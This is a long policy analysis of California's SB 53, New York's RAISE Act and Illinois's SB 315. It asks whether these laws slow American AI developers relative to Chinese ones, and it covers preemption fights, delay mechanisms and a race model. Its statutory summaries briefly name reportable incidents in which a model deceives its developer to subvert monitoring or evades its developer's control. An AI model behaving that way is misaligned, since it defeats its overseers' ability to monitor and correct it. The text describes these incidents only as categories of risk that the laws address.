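# Would state frontier AI laws slow American developers relative to Chinese ones?

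## The claim, the laws and how a slowdown would be measured

State frontier AI laws impose safety or disclosure duties on developers of the most compute-intensive general-purpose AI models. Three American states have such laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP, the usual measure of the computing used in training). Their heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

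Critics object to these laws on several grounds, including cost, free speech and the reach of one state's rules into other states. They also argue that if American states regulate AI, American developers will slow down, Chinese developers will not, and China will overtake the United States. Unlike the other objections, this one rests on a prediction that evidence can support or undermine.

### The argument in its advocates' words

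Unless one federal standard replaces the rules of fifty states, President Trump argued in a statement quoted in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". The executive order he signed on December 11, 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it, and that "excessive State regulation thwarts this imperative". Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that at the signing Trump spoke of companies having to get "50 different approvals from 50 different states", and the White House staff secretary, Will Scharf, spoke of state regulation "that could cripple the industry".

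Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had made the same link three months earlier. According to the automated transcript in PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*, he told an Axios conference that the United States cannot beat China with "50 contradictory standards in 50 states". In remarks collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he also said that Europe chose "heavy-handed prior approval" for the internet while America chose a light touch, and that the American economy, which was equal to Europe's in 1993, is now more than 50 percent larger. He credited both technology and shale gas and oil for that gap, so even by his own account regulation explains only part of it. His comparison is also with a system of prior approval, which SB 53 does not require before a developer releases a model.

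Industry groups made this argument during the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state AI laws. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, warned that state-by-state rules were "holding back the United States in the global AI race against China", in a statement reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The Texas Tribune (2025) quoted Doug Kelly, head of the tech-aligned American Edge Project, making a similar point.

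Nearly all of these statements are about state AI laws as a whole. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that legislation does not concern frontier models. The only state law that the executive order singles out is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and the order describes start-ups as the most burdened companies, although the frontier laws largely do not apply to them. Proof that the 131 laws burden small firms would therefore not show that SB 53 slows OpenAI.

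But the advocates do oppose frontier laws. On September 16, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 became law, Cruz, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr, criticized California's AI rules as a danger to the American position against China (Akin, *Politico AI/Tech Summit*, 2025). In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill with the same 10^26 threshold and much the same duties as SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

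For the argument to hold for frontier laws, the laws must delay American developers noticeably and Chinese developers by less, and the difference must be large enough, relative to any lead American developers hold, to change who is ahead. The argument also assumes that losing the race would be bad, but even if that is true, it is not evidence that any of these conditions is met.

### From SB 1047 to three state laws

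The first attempt at a frontier AI law was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It was stricter than any such law enacted since, with liability and shutdown provisions that its successors lack. Some of the arguments against state laws are still objections to SB 1047. For example, Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, an advocacy piece for federal preemption, cites the bill's liability rules as its example of hasty state action.

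Newsom signed SB 53, the replacement for the vetoed bill, on September 29, 2025. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, called it a "strategic shift" from the earlier bill, which had been criticized for heavy-handed mandates. SB 53 relies instead on publication and reporting. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two states followed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 aligned its definitions with California's. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, which Latham & Watkins describes as modeled substantially on the other two laws.

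SB 53 is the only one of the three with a record in force, and its duties are the template for the rest. The statute, in the copy held in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, turns on the idea of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The duties are these:

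- A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) and uses outside assessors. It must review the framework yearly and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, or at the same moment. The basic report covers matters such as intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card, the technical document that many developers already issue with a model, satisfies the duty if it contains this information.
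- A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. Where the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.
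- Employees whose work concerns these risks have whistleblower protection when they report them.
- Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each.

To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, developers may redact what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

New York's law keeps the framework and the transparency report but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also sets up an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. A repeat violation can cost a developer up to $3 million.

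Illinois goes further. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. From the start of 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model in Illinois. From January 1, 2028, it must also hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must get access to unredacted materials, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The duty to have a framework also starts in 2028, according to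 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft, a government technology vendor, lists the same penalties as New York's, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Lawyers disagree about whether three such laws amount to the patchwork that the advocates fear. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois law adds to "an emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine consider the three statutes substantially harmonized and a de facto national standard, since developers will release the same models in those states as everywhere else. The texts favor the second reading. Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, and where the deadlines differ, a developer that meets the shortest one meets them all. The audit adds to California's requirements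 without contradicting them. Cruz's phrase "contradictory standards" may describe other parts of state AI law, but so far it does not describe the frontier AI laws.

### Federal attempts to displace them

Proponents of the race argument use it to push for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Cruz's committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress again failed to pass a moratorium, and the executive order followed within weeks, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

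An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws. It told the attorney general to form a task force to sue over them, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones and deny the states that have them part of their federal broadband money. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. SB 53 does not fit that category because it regulates what developers publish about their models, not what the models output. Two other instructions are more relevant to the frontier laws. The Commerce list must include laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting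 state ones.

None of this has yet displaced a frontier law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FTC voted in July 2026 to seek comment on a proposed statement, and that Colorado replaced its AI act in May, before any court had ruled on the suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state law. The clearest success of the campaign against state frontier laws is the letter to Utah, which worked through political pressure on a bill that had not passed.

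Proposals in Congress have changed to include federal duties for developers. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Under those terms, a company would have replaced one Illinois audit a year with two federal ones. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A letter from 203 state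 lawmakers in 42 states opposed the freeze.

On July 23 the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. All three state laws center on disclosure and incident reporting, and the Illinois law adds audits.

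The midterm elections of November 2026 then gave Democrats both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19 Trahan released an outline that turns Section 9(b) into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would be preempted. She has not published the full text. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Floor preemption could leave the Illinois audit in place, and with it much of what the industry wanted to remove.

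At the start of December 2026, no federal statute preempts any of the three laws, and those of New York and Illinois are weeks from taking effect. The new majority makes a sweeping moratorium unlikely, but it does not guarantee a federal floor, because its 56 senators are four short of the sixty needed to end a filibuster and Trump keeps his veto. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a Washington panel on December 1 that the objective was a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". His example of conflicting state rules came from online safety, where some laws require age verification and restrict the data needed to perform it. Keith's account includes no comparable example from the frontier laws.

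### Relative slowdown

A race is about relative position, so the delay that a law causes American developers is only half of the quantity at issue. Write *d*(US) for that delay and *d*(CN) for the delay that the same law causes Chinese developers. The relative slowdown is the difference:

*R* = *d*(US) − *d*(CN)

If American developers would lead by *L* days without the law, they lead by *L* − *R* days with it.

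Suppose an American company would release a model on March 1 and a Chinese company would match it on September 1, 184 days later. If a law delayed both releases by ten days, to March 11 and September 11, the American lead would still be 184 days. Everyone would get the models later, which may be good or bad.

| American delay (days) | Chinese delay (days) | Relative slowdown (days) | American lead (days) |
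|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 184 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 184 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 174 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 178 |
| 4 | 10 | −6 | 190 |

People who make the race argument usually assume the third row. But the Chinese delay may not be zero, even where a state has no legal hold on a Chinese company. Some developers use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, and a developer waiting to distill an American model waits longer if that model's release is delayed.

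*R* excludes China's own regulations. They delay Chinese developers whether or not California legislates, so the 184 days already include their effect. They do matter to the related question of which country's rules delay its developers more, which one would answer by subtracting the total delay caused by Chinese rules from the total caused by American ones.

The result also depends on what the law is compared with. If the alternative is no regulation, the delay is only what SB 53 adds to what companies would have done anyway, and California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. State laws could cause no more delay than a federal law like the June draft, or even less.

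The effect of a delay also depends on whether it accumulates. If paperwork makes each American release ten days late but work on the next model carries on as before, the lead falls from 184 days to 174 and stays there. A law that made all development take 2 percent longer would be worse in the long run, because a year's work would take 372 days and the lead would shrink by about a week every year. Even then, all else equal, a 184-day lead would last about 25 years. For China to "easily" catch up because of state laws, the slowdown would have to be far larger than this or the lead very short.

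### Pace, release and market share

People who argue about the AI race use "race" to mean at least three things: the pace of development (how fast a company's best internal models improve), the release date (when customers get to use a model), and market share (whose models, chips and applications the world ends up using). A law can change one of these without changing the others. For example, if a developer finishes a model on schedule but holds it back for two weeks to complete a risk summary, the release date is later, but the pace of development is unchanged if its researchers have already started work on the successor.

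Krishnan has been unusually explicit about which he means. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he explained that the race is about the whole stack of chips, models and applications, and about getting most of the world to use the American one. At the same event he called it a "business strategy" (Axios, 2025). By that definition, a few weeks' delay to a model matters only if it makes customers abroad switch, and price or the supply of chips could easily matter more. Cruz's concern that the winner's values will dominate AI also seems to be about whose systems spread. Trump's image of China catching up better fits a definition based on pace or release.

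CCIA's best-known estimate is that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. How quickly American businesses adopt AI matters economically, but it is a separate question from how quickly developers train frontier models.

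Regulation might even help American developers gain market share, though this is as much a conjecture as the opposite view. Navrina Singh argued in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) that the American effort would falter without the trust of businesses and consumers. She has an interest in the matter because her company, Credo AI, sells AI governance tools.

The duties in the three statutes could affect these outcomes at different stages. The transparency report is due at release, so any delay it causes will show up in release dates. The internal-use summaries and the framework's provisions on internal use apply while a model is still inside the company, so they could in principle affect pace. The Illinois disclosure statement could too, because a large developer is barred from developing a frontier model in the state without one. No duty in any of the three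 laws acts directly on market share. The laws could affect it only through later releases, higher prices or a change in customers' trust in the product.

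## How a state law could delay a developer

A law slows a developer only if it holds up work, draws people or money away from research, or makes managers more cautious about what they release. This could plausibly happen in six ways: work that must be finished before release, staff diverted from research, fear of liability, decisions not to publish a model's weights, relocation, and lost investment. All six are hypotheses about how companies behave, and each, if true, should produce evidence that an outsider could look for.

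### Work that must finish before release

This is the most direct way for a state law to delay a developer, but whether it does depends on what else the company is doing at the time. Project managers call the longest chain of dependent tasks in a project the "critical path." The project cannot finish before that chain does, but other tasks can run somewhat late without moving the finish date.

Take a newly trained model that needs another 30 days of engineering before customers can use it. If a legally required report takes 12 days to write and staff can start on the first day, the report is ready 18 days early and the law causes no delay. But the report may have to include the results of tests on the final version of the model. If those results arrive on day 25, the report is ready on day 37 and the release slips by a week. Write *T* for the day on which the engineering finishes and *C*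 for the day on which the last legal task finishes:

delay = max(0, *C* − *T*)

The formula assumes that different people do the two kinds of work. If the engineers have to write the report themselves, *T* moves too.

Only work that the law adds should count toward the delay. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, observe that leading developers already publish safety policies and model cards but are inconsistent about what they include and when they publish. The law would add almost no delay for a company that would have issued a full system card on launch day anyway, while a company that would have published nothing would have to fit the 12 days into its schedule.

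If a law delayed developers in this way, they would hold finished models until they had completed a legal document. The time between the end of training and release would increase after the law took effect, most of all at the companies that had previously published the least.

### A launch under SB 53, step by step

The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply at different points in a model's life. For a large frontier developer the order is as follows:

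| Stage | Duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Training begins | Have a published frontier AI framework; no filing or approval for the individual model | Before release |
| Staff use the model | Follow the framework's provisions on internal use; send the state summaries of any risk assessments | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule, regardless of the release date |
| Outside experts test the model | No transparency report, because sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment | Before release |
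| Final risk assessment | Do what the framework promises | Before release, if the framework promises it by then |
| Launch | Publish the transparency report | Before release or at the same moment |
| Updates | Publish a new report for a substantially modified version | Before the update or at the same moment |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

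Before launching a finished model, a developer must therefore complete the assessments and the report. Neither needs state approval, and there is no waiting period. Much of the report is simple. The risk summaries take more work, but they describe assessments the developer has already carried out.

The assessments themselves could take much longer. SB 53 does not specify any tests, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the legislature's analysis of the bill, calls its approach "very light-touch". But a large developer must comply with its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million. If a company commits in its framework to four weeks of tests for biological-weapons risks before any release, the law would bar managers from skipping two of those weeks to match a rival's launch date, which they could otherwise do.

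This is the clearest way SB 53 could delay a release, but the constraint is weak because the developer wrote the promise and can change it. The statute, as worded, allows 30 days to publish a change, so a company in a hurry could drop the four-week commitment, release the model and explain the change afterwards, though this would hurt its reputation somewhat. Companies might also write vaguer frameworks from the start, which would reduce both the delay and the safety benefit.

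The duty with the least precedent covers models that developers use internally. In July 2025, when a draft of SB 53 would have made developers publish risk assessments of these models, Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that no major developer published them. The final law requires only confidential summaries. A developer can keep using the model while it prepares them, so the duty mainly takes staff time.

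An incident can also happen before launch, while a model is still in internal use. The developer must report it, but the reporting requirement does not force the company to stop work or postpone the release.

### Staff, liability and investment

Compliance work would slow a developer most if it were done by people who would otherwise improve models. Specialists who can test a model for dangerous capabilities are probably hard to replace, and writing summaries for the state would take them away from research. Hiring lawyers to do the work would cost money but leave the research teams intact. Diverting researchers would slow development, so the effect might not show up in release dates until a later model. An outsider could look for researchers moving into compliance roles, or for slower progress between successive models at covered developers than at similar developers the law doesn't cover.

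Fear of liability could lead a company to run more tests, remove a capability or hold a model back if it is unsure whether a court will later call the release careless. The direct financial risk under SB 53 is small. The maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, because only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large developers. The indirect risk is harder to judge, because a published risk assessment could become evidence in an ordinary negligence suit. If fear of liability were affecting developers, they might withhold features from Californian users, or insurers might charge covered companies more.

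The worry about liability is greatest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify them. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, raised this worry about the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. It argued that developers cannot foresee every misuse of a model they have released, or report within 72 hours unauthorized uses that they cannot see. The argument has some force against that bill, which required developers to judge whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk", but less against SB 53, which has no such test and requires actual harm for three of its four kinds of reportable incident.

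If a law were suppressing open releases, American companies would keep publishing smaller models but withhold the weights of those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or they would train models to just below that threshold. Companies could also withhold the larger models' weights for commercial reasons, so it would matter whether they started doing so before or after the law.

Among other objections to SB 1047, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. The AI Alliance likewise warned that companies might move research out of New York. If a law had this effect, one would expect offices to close and research jobs to leave the state soon after it passed. Moving a laboratory would disrupt its work, but a move from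 San Francisco to Austin would help China only through that disruption. The company might also remain subject to SB 53 after moving. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) notes that California's law does not specifically address a developer's activity within the state, whereas New York's law covered models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York.

Finally, investors who expect a law to reduce profits might put less money into developers, who would then buy fewer chips and train smaller models. The AI Alliance cites more than 40,000 AI-related jobs in New York City and over $21 billion in venture capital since 2018, but these figures describe the industry's size and don't show how much of it the law would remove. A better test would compare how the values of covered and uncovered companies moved when a bill's prospects changed, for example on the day of Newsom's veto.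 This is difficult because several leading developers have no daily share price, and the listed ones have large businesses besides AI.

### Why SB 1047 could have delayed a release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, and to some large modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to put in place cybersecurity protections appropriate to the risk, including the risk from sophisticated attackers. It would also have needed the ability to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control, and a written safety protocol with a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown.

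A late protocol would have delayed the training run and therefore every later step in a model's development. But a company could have written the protocol while assembling data and chips, and reused much of it for the next model, so the delay would probably have been longest the first time.

Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to take reasonable care to build in safeguards. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

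That prohibition could delay a release more than a disclosure duty would. Suppose that tests leave it unclear whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Under SB 53, the developer can publish the unclear result and launch the same day if its own framework allows release. Under SB 1047, it would have had to decide whether the remaining risk was "unreasonable", knowing that a court might disagree after something had gone wrong. No obvious number of tests settles that question, so a cautious company might have kept testing for another month. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, which could have made the release date depend on a judge.

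The same duties would have applied before a company used a model internally, unless the use was for training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company could not have let its engineers write code with a new model until it had assessed the model. This could have slowed development of the next model as well as release of the current one.

For violations of these rules that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages.

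Sources disagree about how much new legal risk SB 1047 would have created. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* argues that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law, and that the bill let them choose how to meet it. It also explains that the shutdown duty did not cover copies of open-weight models outside the developer's control. Phillips-Robins and Singer, however, think the new statutory liability could have added significant legal risk. The two views are compatible because the standard of care was familiar, but the bill would have let the state enforce it before anyone was hurt, with larger penalties for larger models.

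Other parts of SB 1047 would have taken staff time but were less likely to delay a particular release. Independent audits would have been required annually from 2026. Developers would have had up to 30 days after first using or releasing a model to send the attorney general a signed compliance statement, and 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The original RAISE Act imposed fewer duties than SB 1047 but included a similar prohibition. Developers could not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. They also had to implement "appropriate safeguards". DLA Piper warned that the law did not specify which safeguards were appropriate or which risks were unreasonable. That uncertainty could have delayed the release of a finished model. When Hochul signed the act in December 2025, the firm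 reported that she appeared to have agreed with legislators to remove the deployment ban by amendment.

### Newsom's reasons and the sponsors' replies

Speed was a minor part of Newsom's explanation for vetoing SB 1047, so the veto gives little support to the claim that strict safety laws slow developers. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

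He mentioned the risk of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but did not estimate any delay or mention China. He also rejected the view that California should stay out of the matter because it touches on national security, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its lighter duties seem to have mattered more to him than his objection to measuring models by size.

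Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that Governor Newsom's veto message faulted SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he argued that voluntary commitments by AI companies are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

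The three groups that sponsored the bill answered in the same press release. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a gamble, because catastrophic threats from AI may appear quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action attributed the veto to the power of an industry that wants to stay unregulated. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice denied that there was a choice to make between safety and innovation. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That fairly describes the safety protocol but leaves out the prohibition on unreasonably risky releases, which had the greatest potential to cause delay.

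Neither Newsom nor the sponsors of SB 1047 offered evidence about how long the bill would have delayed a model. They disagreed about whether it addressed the right risks.

### Ways in which a law could help developers

Some of the same duties could protect an American lead, and the security duties are the most relevant to competition with China. If a Chinese developer stole the weights of an American model, it could immediately close a gap of months. SB 53 holds large developers to their published plans for securing unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum standard, and the companies already have strong reasons to prevent theft. The law would help only where making a public commitment led managers to spend more on security. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the law had prevented any thefts.

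A law could also prevent incidents that force a developer to stop work, as some did in 2026. Suppose that a law delays each of four releases a year by two days, adding eight days in total. If it also cuts the yearly chance of a 60-day pause from 30 to 15 percent, it saves nine days a year on average, for a net gain of one day. If it cuts the chance only to 25 percent, it saves three days, for a net loss of five. These numbers are invented, but they show why an estimate of the law's effect should include the pauses it prevents as well as the delays from paperwork. A pause in training also sets a developer back more than an equally long delay in filing a report, because it slows development itself.

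SB 53 might reduce serious incidents by making covered companies keep their safety commitments and by protecting employees who report dangers. From 2027, the state will also publish an annual summary of reported incidents, which could help developers learn about each other's failures. Even if these measures work, better reporting could make incidents look more common at first.

The remaining possibility is that a law could increase customer trust. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned around the time of the veto, concludes that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. It cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. So there is some distrust to overcome, but the survey does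 not show whether a published risk report would change anyone's mind. Any benefit would appear first in sales, for example if business customers began asking for such reports before signing a contract. It would speed up development only if the extra revenue paid for more research.

### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) uses game theory to analyze how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so any increase in safety slows a team by an equal amount. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

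A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore cuts safety and overtakes whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader chooses exactly Δ/*e*, or full safety if that figure is above 1. The leader can therefore choose more safety when its lead is larger or enmity is lower.

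The paper does not analyze a legal burden that falls on only one side, but we can add one by subtracting an amount *k* from the American team's capability. With an American lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and no burden, the American team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and wins. With a burden of 0.02, its effective lead falls to 0.18. It still wins, but it lowers its safety level to 0.36, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 64 percent. China gets ahead only if *k* exceeds the lead of 0.2. In this model, a small burden that does not itself improve safety raises the chance of disaster without changing the winner.

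A minimum safety standard can have a much larger effect. If a law forced the American team to choose a safety level of 0.6, the Chinese team could win with a level just under 0.4. It would prefer to win this way, because its own victory would be worth almost 0.4 to it and an American victory only 0.3. This is the most coherent form of the race argument, and it applies much better to a ban on risky releases than to SB 53, which sets no minimum level of safety.

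When nobody knows who is ahead, a handicap on the American team alone lowers its chance of winning gradually. If both teams choose the same level of safety, that chance is ½(1 − *k*/*μ*)², where *k* is the handicap and *μ* is the maximum capability. A handicap equal to 1 percent of the maximum capability lowers the chance from 50 to about 49 percent, and a handicap of 10 percent lowers it to 40.5 percent.

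These results depend on assumptions that fit some versions of the AI race poorly. The model has a single finish line and one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and share the market. It leaves out theft and distillation, which let followers benefit from a leader's progress. Most importantly, it assumes that safety always slows developers down, which is part of what anyone making the race argument has to prove. In the model, a small slowdown on one side changes the winner only when the race is very close, but this result doesn't establish how much SB 53 slows developers, or whether it slows them at all.

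## Which developers the thresholds cover

A law can slow only the developers it covers. The state frontier AI laws cover developers based mainly on how much computing power they used to train their models and how much revenue they had the previous year. Revenue is usually easy to find, but many companies keep their training compute secret, so any list of covered developers relies partly on inference.

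### The thresholds in each text

The figure of 10^26 operations goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. All the texts use it, but they combine it with different tests of cost and revenue:

| Text | Training compute | Training cost | Developer's size | Additional route |
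|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | More than $100 million | No test | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | No test | More than $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | None |
| RAISE Act, original | More than 10^26 | More than $100 million | More than $100 million spent in total on training frontier models | Distilling a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million |
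| RAISE Act, amended | More than 10^26 | No test | Same as SB 53 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | No test | Same as SB 53 | None |

The cost test in the vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, would have priced a training run at the average market rate for cloud computing when training began, regardless of what the developer actually paid. The original New York act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the same method and counted only the final training run.

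A cost test excludes more models as computing gets cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. That is above SB 1047's $100 million threshold, so the bill would have covered the model. If the rent fell to $1.40, the same run would cost $97 million and the bill would not have covered it. The enacted laws do not exclude models based on training cost.

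SB 1047's fine-tuning tier determined who was responsible for a modified model. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a developer with its own duties. Below that level, the modified model would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it did not cause critical harm. This was one reason developers of open-weight models worried about the bill.

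During the drafting of SB 53, amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's March 2026 amendment replaced its spending test with the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

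### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the computing used in training:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

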